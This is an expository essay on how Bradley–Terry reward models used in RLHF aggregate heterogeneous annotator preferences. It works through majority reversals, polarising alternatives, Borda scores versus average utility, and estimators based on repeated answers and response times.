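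Real comparisons often depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but that alone does not imply a reversal. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and LLM Arena's human votes between language models, and rejected it for all eight. Win rates can fail to fit any Bradley–Terry scores and still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as in the earlier population with win rates of 74%, 74% and 98%. To measure how often reversals occur, researchers would need reliable win rates for every pair in a set of alternatives.

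### A theorem for other noise models

Noothigattu and colleagues also consider the wider class of models in which one alternative beats another with probability F(d), where d is the difference between their scores. They prove that maximum likelihood can violate pairwise majority consistency whenever F is strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave, as the logistic and normal curves are. Strict log-concavity means that the graph of log F always bends downwards, which ensures at most one best fit once one score is fixed and the comparisons connect all the alternatives.

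The theorem implies that for each such model, there is some dataset where the majority preferences form a ranking but the model's best fit contradicts it, though the model need not fail on every dataset.

The proof begins with a dataset in which a ties 5–5 with both b and c, while b beats c 100–1. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. **The score of a must be exactly halfway between those of b and c.** Suppose it were closer to one of them. Because a has the same even record against both, moving it to the mirror-image position would give the same likelihood. By strict concavity, the average of the two sets of scores would give a higher likelihood, so neither could have been the best fit.
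2. **The score of b must be above that of c.** If b were level with c or below it, raising b, and raising a by half as much, would increase the likelihood because of b's 100 wins. The order is therefore b, a, c, with a real gap between b and a.
3. **A very small change gives a its majorities without closing the gap.** Add a small amount ε to a's wins over b and over c. The majorities now give the ranking a, b, c. The best-fitting scores change continuously with the data, so for a small enough ε, b remains above a.

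The paper's proof uses unequal comparison counts, but the general result, like the numerical example, doesn't depend on them. The same three steps apply if *a* ties *b* and *c* over 101 comparisons each, with 50.5 wins on each side. The small change can then transfer part of a win from *b* to *a* and from *c* to *a*, which keeps the comparison counts equal. Fractional wins can be made whole by multiplying every count by the same number, which leaves the fit unchanged.

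The proof also shows that populations are most at risk when a's two majorities are very narrow, because almost any clear majority for b over c is then enough to put b first. For the logistic curve with equal counts, this follows from z > 2x + y, since the right-hand side approaches zero as x and y do.

The theorem doesn't cover distributions such as the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that its cumulative curve is not log-concave, so it doesn't settle whether a violation occurs there. Xiao and colleagues avoid the violation by changing the data. They show that training on one majority label per pair, rather than on every individual choice, makes the fit follow the majorities when the majorities form a ranking.

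### A trade-off or a defect?

Noothigattu and colleagues see their counterexamples as reflecting a trade-off rather than as pathological. The model preserves a strong preference, even if this means overriding a majority elsewhere. In their example, it preserves the strong preference for b over c but overrides the narrow majority for a over b. They add that the counterexamples may point to settings where such models are unsuitable. Overall, they consider pairwise majority consistency less universally desirable than monotonicity or Pareto efficiency, which protects unanimous preferences, and they read their results as some support for using these models.

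Other researchers are more critical. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model should return blue when most people's first choice is blue, and that alignment methods should avoid outcomes like the one in their example. Ge and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, call current practice "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". They base this harsher judgment partly on a different finding, that linear reward functions can contradict even a unanimous preference.

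The trade-off is easiest to defend when one person made all the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks b over c ten times out of eleven probably values b much more than c, while someone who picks a over b three times out of five is close to indifferent, so it is reasonable to give the clearer difference more weight. With many annotators, a 10–1 result may only mean that ten people slightly prefer b and one prefers c. It measures how widely people agree, which may have little to do with how strongly they prefer b. Whether ranking b first serves the annotators therefore depends on their utilities.

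## When every majority agrees with the average utility and the fit does not

To compare the fit with what annotators value, write annotator i's utility for x as

u_i(x) = ū(x) + ε_i(x),

where ū(x) is the average utility of x and ε_i(x) is annotator i's deviation from it. For each alternative, the deviations average to zero over the population.

Heterogeneity is symmetric if annotators' deviations from the average utilities have the same joint distribution across alternatives as their negatives. In a finite population, this means that every annotator has an opposite. If one annotator puts a's utility 4 above average and b's 1 below, another puts a's 4 below and b's 1 above. Aouad and colleagues prove that under this condition the majority in every pair favours the alternative with the higher average utility. The fitted utility can still rank the other alternative higher, contradicting both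 the majority and the average.

### Why the majorities follow the average

Take two alternatives x and y. Let Δ = ū(x) − ū(y) be the gap between their average utilities, and let η = ε(x) − ε(y) be the difference between one annotator's two deviations. The share of comparisons that x wins is

P(x, y) = E[σ(Δ + η)],

with the expectation taken over annotators. Under symmetric heterogeneity, η and −η have the same distribution, so P(x, y) also equals E[σ(Δ − η)]. Averaging the two expressions and using σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t) gives

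P(x, y) − 1/2 = ½ · E[σ(η + Δ) − σ(η − Δ)].

If Δ is positive, η + Δ is larger than η − Δ for every annotator. Since σ is strictly increasing, the difference in the brackets is positive, and x wins more than half the comparisons. If Δ is negative, x wins fewer than half, and if Δ is zero, the two alternatives tie.

The proof uses only the facts that the logistic curve is strictly increasing and that its values at t and −t add up to 1. The normal cumulative distribution function has both properties, so the result also holds for Thurstone–Mosteller noise. The result also rules out majority cycles, because the majorities follow the order of ū(x).

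Some noise in annotators' answers helps rule out ties between alternatives whose average utilities differ. If annotators never make mistakes, a majority depends only on how many people prefer each alternative, and the proof shows only that the majority never opposes the average.

### Why the symmetry has to be joint

It is not enough for the deviations to be symmetric for each alternative separately. Suppose the pair (ε(x), ε(y)) takes the values (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Each deviation is symmetric on its own, since it is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the differences ε(x) − ε(y) are −1, −1 and 2, which average to zero but are negative for two thirds of annotators.

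Now suppose the average utility of x is 0.1 higher than that of y. The three types of annotator have gaps of −0.9, −0.9 and 2.1, so they choose x 28.9%, 28.9% and 89.1% of the time. x wins only 49.0% of all comparisons, so it loses the majority despite its higher average utility. It wins the majority only when its average lead exceeds about 0.16.

Joint symmetry fails here because some people have the deviations (−1, 0) but nobody has the opposite, (1, 0). The proof requires only that the difference η be symmetric for each pair, which joint symmetry guarantees. Deviations that are symmetric for each alternative and independent across alternatives also make η symmetric.

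### A polarising alternative

Consider a population in which everyone agrees about b and c but not about a:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the annotators | 5.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The other half | −2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

The deviations for a are +4 and −4, and those for b and c are zero, so heterogeneity is symmetric. The win rates are

- a over b: (σ(4.2) + σ(−3.8))/2 = (0.985 + 0.022)/2 ≈ 0.504
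- a over c: (σ(5.2) + σ(−2.8))/2 = (0.995 + 0.057)/2 ≈ 0.526
- b over c: σ(1) ≈ 0.731

As the proof requires, the majorities give the ranking a, b, c, the same as the averages. But if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates are 51.5% for a, 61.4% for b and 37.2% for c. The fit follows these, with scores of

r(a) = 0, r(b) ≈ 0.271, r(c) ≈ −0.392.

It ranks b first, against both the average utilities and a complete, coherent set of majorities.

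The reversal comes from how a and b do against c. On average, people value a above c by 1.2 and b above c by only 1, yet a beats c 52.6% of the time and b beats c 73.1%. Supporters of a almost always choose it over c and opponents almost never do, so their choices nearly cancel. The supporters' utility gap of 5.2 is nearly twice the opponents' gap of 2.8, but both fall on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where the extra size barely changes how often people choose a. Everyone's mild preference for b over c falls on the steep part, and no opposing group offsets it. Halpern and colleagues report this bias against divisive alternatives, which here works against a, the alternative with the highest average utility.

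With k = 5 in the idealised RLHF formula, the fitted scores multiply the odds of b against a by about 3.9, whereas the average utilities would have multiplied the odds of a against b by about 2.7.

### How much disagreement it takes

The next table keeps the three average utilities at 1.2, 1 and 0 and changes only how far annotators differ over a.

| Deviation for a | a beats b | a beats c | r(b) | r(c) | Fitted ranking |
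|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 76.9% | −0.20 | −1.20 | a, b, c |
| ±1 | 53.9% | 72.5% | −0.10 | −1.04 | a, b, c |
| ±2 | 52.1% | 63.5% | 0.07 | −0.73 | b, a, c |
| ±3 | 50.9% | 56.4% | 0.21 | −0.51 | b, a, c |
| ±4 | 50.4% | 52.6% | 0.27 | −0.39 | b, a, c |

With no disagreement, the fit recovers the averages exactly. As disagreement grows, a's win rates fall towards one half, and b's fitted score overtakes a's when the deviation reaches about 1.6. In the limit, a ties with both rivals, and its score is halfway between theirs, about 0.32 below b's.

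The average utility lost to the reversal then has no upper bound. If half the annotators value a at 30 and half at −10, its average is 10, ten times that of b. The fit still puts b first by about 0.32, because a wins only 50.001% of its comparisons with b.

That figure also weakens the example as a practical warning, because a majority this thin is almost impossible to detect. Even in the original version, where a beats b 50.4% of the time, annotators would have to compare a with b about 80,000 times before the margin reached two standard errors. A developer who wanted to follow the majority would usually not know which alternative it preferred.

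The fit can also disagree with majorities that aren't thin. Suppose three equal groups value a at 15, 5 and −5, and everyone values b at 4 and c at 0. The averages are 5, 4 and 0, and heterogeneity is again symmetric. Now a beats b 57.7% of the time and c 66.7% of the time, margins large enough to detect with a few hundred comparisons. But b beats c 98.2% of the time, and the fit puts b about 0.25 above a.

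Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that such cases exist, using annotators who always choose what they prefer. In their example, 60% of people value a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Alternative a beats each rival 60% of the time, but b beats c 90% of the time, so b has the highest average win rate. This population isn't symmetric, so its majorities weren't guaranteed to follow the averages. Symmetric heterogeneity guarantees that they will for a whole class of populations, and the polarising example shows that the fit can fail even within that class.

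### Is it wrong to discount strong feelings?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another way to see what the fit leaves out. If annotators make no mistakes, an alternative's average win rate is its average percentile across annotators. Each annotator's percentile for an alternative is the share of alternatives they value less, with ties counting half. Someone who values a at 5.2 therefore contributes the same amount as someone who values it at 520 if both rank it first.

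They point out that this can neglect a minority with a great deal at stake, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A developer might reasonably want to limit how much any one annotator can influence a model by feeling strongly.

This is a better defence of majority voting than of the fit. A vote between a and b also ignores strength of feeling, apart from its effect on how reliably people answer. In the example with three groups, two prefer a to b, and a wins the vote. The fit puts b first because of how both alternatives do against c, which is nobody's favourite, and limiting the influence of strong feelings doesn't require ranking them that way.

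### When no alternative is more divisive than another

The polarising example depends on people disagreeing about a and agreeing about b and c. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks alternatives by average utility if the deviations for different alternatives are independent and identically distributed, under a mild condition that rules out ties between unequal averages.

This is because the difference between two deviations then has the same distribution for every pair. The win rate of x over y is therefore G(ū(x) − ū(y)), where G is the same increasing function for every pair. If x has a higher average utility than y, it beats every third alternative at least as often as y does, and it beats y more than half the time. Its average win rate is therefore higher, and so is its fitted score.

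The theorem doesn't require each deviation to be symmetric, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. But its requirements that deviations be identically distributed and independent exclude a lot of ordinary disagreement. Under the first, a response on abortion can't divide people more than a recipe does if the two are ever compared. Under the second, an annotator's unusual liking for one response can't help predict their liking for a similar one. Independence is hard to meet because responses to the same prompt often share a tone or a political slant.

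### Preferences over features

Suppose responses share numerical features, such as length and accuracy, and each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them. Annotator i's weights form the preference vector β_i, and the weights of the average utility form the average vector β̄. Let the reward model also be a weighted sum of these features, with weight vector θ. With θ = β̄, it would represent the average utility exactly, so if the fitted model does not, the cause is the pooling.

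Write X for the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and P(X) for the share of annotators' choices that go to the first. At the best fit,

E[X · σ(X·θ)] = E[X · P(X)].

The fit matches one total for each feature, which is the counterpart of matching average win rates. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain what this means for annotators in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Suppose the fitted model chooses between responses in pairs like those in its training data, picking each response with the probability it predicts. Every annotator then gets the same expected utility as if an annotator drawn at random for each pair made the choice.

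The condition becomes more informative if X has a normal distribution with mean zero. Rescale the features so that their differences are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables, then states that E[X · g(X·β)] = E[g′(X·β)] · β for any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast. Applying it to both sides gives

w(θ) · θ = E[w(β_i) · β_i], where w(β) = E[σ′(X·β)].

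The fitted vector therefore points in the same direction as a weighted mean of the annotators' vectors, with weights w(β). Since σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is the variance of a single choice when the gap is t, w(β) measures how unpredictable an annotator's choices are. The weight depends only on the length of β. It is near 0.25 for an annotator who answers almost at random and falls towards zero as choices become more predictable.

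Annotators with strong preferences still have more influence in total, because their vectors are longer. But that influence, the length times the weight, soon levels off. It is 0.21 for a vector of length 1, 0.38 for length 5 and 0.39 for length 10, and it never exceeds 0.40. In the average utility, doubling the length of someone's vector doubles their influence. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Aouad and colleagues say the standard method gives too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

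This is not clearly an error, because the Bradley–Terry model measures utility relative to noise. A long vector may mean that an annotator cares a lot or that they answer carefully. If two annotators care equally but one is more careful, the average vector gives the careful one more influence, and the fit partly undoes this. The case against the fit is strongest when vector lengths reflect how much people care.

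### Two types of annotator

Aouad and colleagues give a two-type population in which this reweighting skews the fit. Suppose the first feature is accuracy and the second is flattery. Half the annotators have the vector (2, −1), so they value accuracy and dislike flattery. The other half have (0, 1), so they like flattery and are indifferent to accuracy.

The average vector is (1, 0), so the population on average values accuracy and is neutral about flattery. The deviations from it, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are opposites, so heterogeneity is symmetric. The majority favours the more accurate response in every pair that differs in accuracy.

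The first vector has length √5 and the second has length 1. Their weights are about 0.141 and 0.207, so the weighted mean is

½ · [0.141 · (2, −1) + 0.207 · (0, 1)] ≈ (0.141, 0.033).

Solving for the length as well gives a fitted vector of about (0.62, 0.14). Its second component is positive, so the reward model learns to reward flattery. The annotators who dislike flattery choose more predictably and therefore have less influence on the fit.

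In their printed calculation, Aouad and colleagues subtract the two weights in the opposite order, which would make the second component negative and penalise flattery. This looks like a sign error. It doesn't affect their conclusion that the fit misses the average direction, because that requires only a nonzero difference.

The fitted vector is about 13 degrees from the average one. With normally distributed features, the two disagree on 13/180 of random pairs, or about 7%. Suppose x is more accurate than y by 0.5 and less flattering by 3. For the first type, x has 4 more utility than y, so this type chooses x 98.2% of the time. For the second type, x has 3 less utility than y, so this type chooses x 4.7% of the time. Overall, x wins 51.5% of comparisons and its average utility is 0.5 higher than y's, but the fitted model scores y higher and predicts that x wins only 47.0%.

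### When the bias vanishes

Symmetric heterogeneity doesn't prevent this, because opposite deviations from the average usually produce vectors of different lengths. If the average is (1, 0), two annotators who deviate from it by (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1). They get different weights, so their deviations don't cancel.

Aouad and colleagues give a condition that restores the cancellation. Each annotator's deviation has a part along the average vector and a part perpendicular to it. The condition requires the perpendicular part to be symmetric around zero among annotators with the same parallel part, so each annotator has a counterpart with the same parallel part and the opposite perpendicular part. The two annotators' vectors have equal lengths and equal weights, so the perpendicular parts cancel and the fitted vector lies along the average one.

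The two-type population violates the condition because everyone who cares more than average about accuracy also dislikes flattery. Adding equal numbers of annotators with the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1) would make the condition hold. The population would then include people who care strongly about accuracy and like flattery, and the fit would give flattery zero weight, as the average does.

Conditional symmetry ensures that the fitted vector lies on the same line as the average, but in some asymmetric populations it could point the opposite way. Symmetric heterogeneity rules this out. Since every majority follows the average, choices in the data are positively related to average utility, and the fitted vector must be less than 90 degrees from the average one. This bound holds even without conditional symmetry, and with normally distributed features it means that the fit agrees with the average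 on more than half of random pairs.

Aouad and colleagues call the conditional requirement "quite stringent". If preference vectors are normally distributed, it holds only when deviations along the average vector are uncorrelated with deviations perpendicular to it. This condition is met if annotators vary equally and independently in every direction. It fails if, say, people who care most about accuracy also tend to want shorter answers.

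Under the reweighting formula, the fit also points the same way as the average if the length of an annotator's vector (how strongly they feel) is independent of its direction (what they want), because the weights then don't favour any direction. This is the case when everyone agrees on the direction and differs only in strength, and when everyone feels equally strongly about different things.

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence on half of this. They fitted a separate preference vector to each participant in four datasets of human choices. In the datasets on kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, participants differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, so pooling their choices should distort the direction only slightly. Participants disagreed about direction in a dataset of trolley problems and in Community Alignment, a set of choices between language-model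 responses from which the researchers used 2,387 annotators. People who annotate language-model responses can therefore disagree in the way the bias requires.

It is harder to establish whether annotators who want different things also differ in how strong their preferences are. The researchers reduced each response to 15 features, a number they chose for ease of interpretation. An annotator who cares about something those features omit looks less decisive than they are. Small samples have the opposite effect, because an annotator whose few recorded choices all fit a single direction looks perfectly decisive.

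## When the majority itself disagrees with the average utility

Under symmetric heterogeneity, following the majority in every pair would correct the fit. Without that symmetry, a majority can prefer the alternative with the lower average utility, and a method that follows the majority will then rank that alternative higher.

### A mild majority and a minority with more at stake

Aouad and colleagues give a case with only two alternatives, a new option and a default that everyone values at 0. A majority of annotators, 70%, value the new option at 1, and the other 30% value it at −M. Its average utility is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is below the default's whenever M is above 7/3. At M = 10 it is −2.3.

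Supporters choose the new option σ(1) = 73.1% of the time, and opponents almost never choose it. Its share of all choices is therefore

0.7 × 0.7311 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 51.2%,

and its fitted score is ln(0.512/0.488) ≈ 0.047 above the default. The fit agrees with the majority, as it always does with two alternatives, so switching to majority rule would not help. Both contradict the average.

A larger M barely changes the data, because opponents already reject the new option nearly every time. As M grows, the option's average utility falls without limit, but its win rate stays above 51.1%. A supporter chooses it 23.1 percentage points more often than half the time, and an opponent chooses it at most 50 points less often than half the time. One opponent therefore offsets at most 2.16 supporters, however much the opponent stands to lose. The new option wins whenever supporters make up more than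 68.4% of the population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company with the same problem. It trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of them are high-income students who would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grants.

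The majority of choices can also differ from the majority of people. If supporters made up 60% of the population instead of 70%, most people would still prefer the new option, but it would win only 43.9% of choices. This is because supporters care little and often pick the default by mistake, while opponents hardly ever pick the new option by mistake. Noise in people's answers therefore gives some weight to how strongly they feel. That weight is enough to make the majority of choices agree with average utility when supporters are 60% of the population, but not when they are 70%.

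### Why no method can repair this from single choices

In a second population, everybody values the new option at 0.047. The new option again wins 51.2% of choices, but its average utility is positive. If each annotator answers once, both populations produce a list of independent choices with 51.2% for the new option. Any method must treat the two datasets alike, so it will be wrong about one of the populations. Recruiting more annotators would only make the estimate of 51.2% more precise.

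Gölz and colleagues extend this argument to many alternatives and work out how much average utility it can cost. Their population has one special alternative, a, and a large number of ordinary ones. In the units used here, one version is as follows:

- A small minority values a at 10 and every ordinary alternative at 0.
- Everyone else values a at 0 and every ordinary alternative at 0.1.

The minority's share p is set so that the two groups' effects on the win rate cancel:

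p · (σ(10) − 1/2) = (1 − p) · (σ(0.1) − 1/2).

This gives p ≈ 4.8%. Alternative a then wins exactly half of its comparisons with each ordinary alternative, and the ordinary alternatives tie with one another because nobody distinguishes between them. Every pair would split 50–50 whichever alternative were the special one, so a method can only guess which one it is. With many alternatives, it will almost certainly guess wrong. The average utility is about 0.476 for a and about 0.095 for each ordinary alternative, so a wrong guess yields about a fifth of the average utility of a.

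The loss grows with the minority's strength of feeling. If the minority values a at M and the majority's mild preference shrinks towards zero, the ratio between the two averages approaches

(M/2) · (1 + e^(−M)) / (1 − e^(−M)),

or roughly M/2 when M is large. This is a lower bound on the distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the one obtained, of any method that sees one choice per person.

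Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved an impossibility result for annotators who never make mistakes. Asking such annotators the same question again would be useless, because they always pick their favourite, whether the utility gap is 1 or 1,000. With Bradley–Terry noise, the rate of mistakes depends on the gap, so several answers from the same person can contain information that single answers from many people lack.

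A method must also be able to use that information to overrule the majority. Gölz and colleagues change their example slightly so that a loses narrowly to every ordinary alternative. It is then a Condorcet loser, even though its average utility is about five times that of any other alternative. They prove that, however many comparisons each person provides, the same lower bound applies to any rule that almost never selects a Condorcet loser. A similar change to the example extends the bound to rules that almost always select a Condorcet winner. In populations like these, no rule can both respect majorities and maximise average utility, even with better data.

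### What Borda scores and average utility discount

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the two targets in a common form. Suppose annotators make no mistakes, and let F_i(t) be the share of alternatives that annotator i values at t or less. Then, apart from ties,

Borda score of x = E[F_i(u_i(x))]

average utility of x = E[u_i(x)],

where both expectations run over annotators. The first line is the average percentile described earlier, and the second leaves each utility as it is.

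The Borda score therefore weights a gap between two utilities by the share of alternatives that lie within it. If one annotator's utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising an alternative from 0 to 1 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but raising it from 2 to 3 moves it only from the 97.7th to the 99.9th. The Borda score thus discounts very strong likes and dislikes and magnifies small differences in the middle, where most alternatives lie. Average utility counts equal gaps equally, so a few people's strong preferences can outweigh many people's slight ones.

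If annotators answer with Bradley–Terry noise, the average of σ(t − u_i(z)) over opponents z replaces F_i(t). This curve rises more gradually but still stays between 0 and 1, which is why comparisons with the opponents in the 70/30 example could not give a loss of 10 ten times the weight of a gain of 1.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which the majority and the Borda score agree on the wrong alternative. The "voters" are three queries to a language model, and the alternatives are three strategies for answering them. The model cannot tell the queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all three. The utilities below are one set that matches the totals and Borda points in their example:

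| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

C has the highest total, although it is not the best strategy for any query. A beats both rivals on two of the three queries, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the most Borda points. A beats C by 0.1 on each of the first two queries and loses by 0.8 on the third, but each of these gaps counts as one place in a ranking.

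Zhao and colleagues call C a compromise candidate. They argue that useful reasoning habits, such as going back to check earlier steps, are often like C. Such a habit makes an answer look slightly worse when it wasn't needed and much better when it was, so preference data will tend to suppress it. This problem can arise even when people don't disagree, since one labeller with one set of standards could have supplied every label in the example.

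These labels contain no noise, which would help the majority agree with the average utility. If labellers followed the Bradley–Terry model with the utilities in the table, they would choose almost at random between A and C on the first two queries, and C would win 54.7% of all comparisons between A and C. If they nearly always chose C on the third query, A would need to win more than about 75% of the comparisons on the first two to regain the majority.

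### Which target should a reward model have?

The case for average utility starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which derives it from the assumptions that choices between risky prospects are coherent and that individuals are treated equally. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) adds an argument specific to preference data. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change their choices, so a ranking of alternatives should not depend on that constant.

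Suppose one annotator values x at 1 and y at 2, and another values x at 5 and y at 3. A rule that maximises the lowest utility picks y, whose lowest utility is 2, over x, whose lowest is 1. If we add 10 to both of the first annotator's utilities, the lowest utility becomes 5 for x and 3 for y, so the rule picks x. The sum of utilities is higher for x both times. Shirali and colleagues consider rules that score each alternative using only people's utilities for that alternative. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities (plus a constant) keeps the same ranking when a constant is added to one person's utilities. With equal weights, this amounts to ranking by average utility.

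The most serious objection is that equal weights require a common unit. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers. That work traces Arrow's theorem, the classic proof that no voting procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, to the assumption that people's utilities cannot be compared. If utilities can be compared, utilitarian averages become possible. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit, but that unit reflects how carefully people answer as well as how strongly they feel. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish that one person's unit matters as much as another's.

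A majoritarian can avoid the problem by never measuring strength of preference. Each person has one vote, and nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly or appearing to. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. These properties would appeal to a company that must justify its model's behaviour to people who disagree.

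Majority rule gives a trivial benefit the same weight as a necessity. In the Pell Grant example, it lets high-income students' mild boredom outweigh other students' ability to pay for college. Rights or fixed rules, like those that protect minorities in democracies, are a reasonable remedy when the developer knows in advance which interests need protection, but a reward model also ranks responses to millions of prompts that nobody has examined.

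The case for Borda is its preference for broadly acceptable alternatives. Shirali and colleagues have an example that can be read for or against this view. Three equal groups rate summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it has both the highest Borda score and majority support. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" because no group strongly favours the medium summary. But a long summary would give one group a utility of 4 and the other two nothing, and someone who wanted every group to get something could reasonably prefer the medium one.

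They also applied the comparison to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers, they estimated utilities for three political groups. The option with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, whereas "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. This is weak evidence about preferences, because the respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone.

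Borda can choose badly between compromises and other alternatives because ranks do not show how good a second choice is. Strategy C is second on every query and almost as good as the best each time, yet Borda ranks it below A, which has a lower average utility. The medium summary is also nobody's last choice, but for two of the groups it is a poor substitute for their favourite. Borda picks it despite its lower average utility.

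Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also rewards dishonesty. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, red beat blue by 7 points to 6, although three people ranked blue first. If two of those three falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 points and blue would win. Annotators could therefore influence a reward model by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite.

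Average utility is the only one of these three targets that properly accounts for unequal stakes, but ordinary preference data can identify only the other two. A developer who collects one anonymous choice per person cannot in practice target average utility without assuming something like symmetric heterogeneity.

### Asking the same person again

Aiyer and Shao take average utility as the target, without arguing that it is the right one, and ask how many repeated answers each person must give to recover the ranking by average utility. In their setting the alternatives are language models, and each person compares two models on one task d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. The number of people can be as large as necessary. They prove that d must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this is enough.

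Let p be a person's probability of choosing x over y. One answer per person is too few because it determines only the population average of p, while the average utility gap is proportional to the average of ln(p/(1 − p)). If each person answers d times, the probability that a person gives a particular sequence with w wins for x is p^w · (1 − p)^(d − w), a polynomial in p of degree d. The data then determine the averages of p, p², …, p^d, but nothing else about the distribution of p.

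The curve ln(p/(1 − p)) is not a polynomial, so some error remains for every d. Aiyer and Shao use this error to construct two populations that produce identical data when each person gives d answers, but whose average utility gaps have opposite signs. The logarithm appears because the error shrinks exponentially with d and no faster.

Reaching this limit takes some care because the obvious method can bias the result. That method estimates each person's utility gap from their d answers, clips the estimate to the possible range, and averages over people. Clipping seems necessary because someone who picks x every time would otherwise get an infinite estimate. But when a person's true gap is the largest possible, clipping lowers their estimate to the maximum if they happen to pick x too often, and leaves it below the maximum if they pick x too rarely. Their estimates are therefore too low on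 average, by an amount proportional to 1/√d.

Averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias. To make it smaller than Δ, d must be of order 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for Δ = 0.01, whereas log(1/Δ) is less than 5.

One of their better methods uses the identity

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p^k is the chance that x wins k comparisons in a row, and repeated answers give an unbiased estimate of it. If x wins W of a person's d comparisons, the method assigns that person the value H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. The expected value equals the sum of the first d terms of the series, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

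Applied to the 70/30 example with M = 10 and unlimited people, this estimator gives:

| Answers per person | Estimated average utility of the new option |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.04 |
| 10 | −0.18 |
| True value | −2.3 |

Four answers per person are enough to get the sign of the average utility difference right, and therefore the ranking, but the estimated size of the difference is still far off after ten. An opponent with a true loss of 10 would choose the new option only about once in 22,000 attempts, so they will almost always reject it ten times out of ten. Those ten rejections give an estimate of −2.9, and they cannot distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 20.

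The logarithm's constant also depends on how strong feelings can be relative to noise. In Aiyer and Shao's lower bound, each extra answer multiplies the main part of the unavoidable error by tanh(G/4), where G is the largest possible gap in the units used here. This factor is 0.46 for G = 2, so that part of the error more than halves with each answer, but it is 0.987 for G = 10. Repetition therefore reduces the error quickly when preferences are moderate, but much more slowly when a minority has an enormous amount at stake.

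Most people don't need to answer many questions. Another of their methods draws a random number of questions for each person and gives more weight to the rare long sequences. In one set of simulations, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person per task. The number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ².

The harder practical problem is that the theory requires a person's repeated answers to be independent. Someone who sees the same two responses five times will probably remember what they said. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person's answers to a repeated question may be perfectly correlated, in which case asking again adds no information. Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone has the same, known level of noise, so under their method someone who answers with unusual care will appear to have strong preferences.

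Shirali and colleagues show that linking each choice to just one other by the same annotator allows a partial correction for heterogeneity. They study methods that train the language model directly on choices, without a separate reward model. If every type of annotator labels every pair, these methods can recover the best policy for average utility, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct training loss can use the discarded pairs and still converge to that policy. Training a separate reward model for each type makes use of these pairs but requires more training and storage.

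### Response times

Echenique and colleagues need only one choice per person if the interface also records how long the choice took. They assume the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people make quick decisions. In this model, the evidence for x over y follows a random walk in continuous time, starting at zero. The walk's average speed and direction, called the drift v, is the person's utility for x minus their utility for y. The person chooses x when the walk reaches an upper boundary b, or y when it reaches −b.

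The chance of choosing x is σ(2bv), so this is the Bradley–Terry model with response times added. Stronger preferences produce faster decisions. With b = 1/2, which matches the scale used here, supporters in the 70/30 example take 0.231 units of time on average and opponents take 0.050. If the opponents' loss were 20 instead of 10, their choices would look the same but they would decide twice as fast. Response times therefore still vary with strength of preference when choices no longer do.

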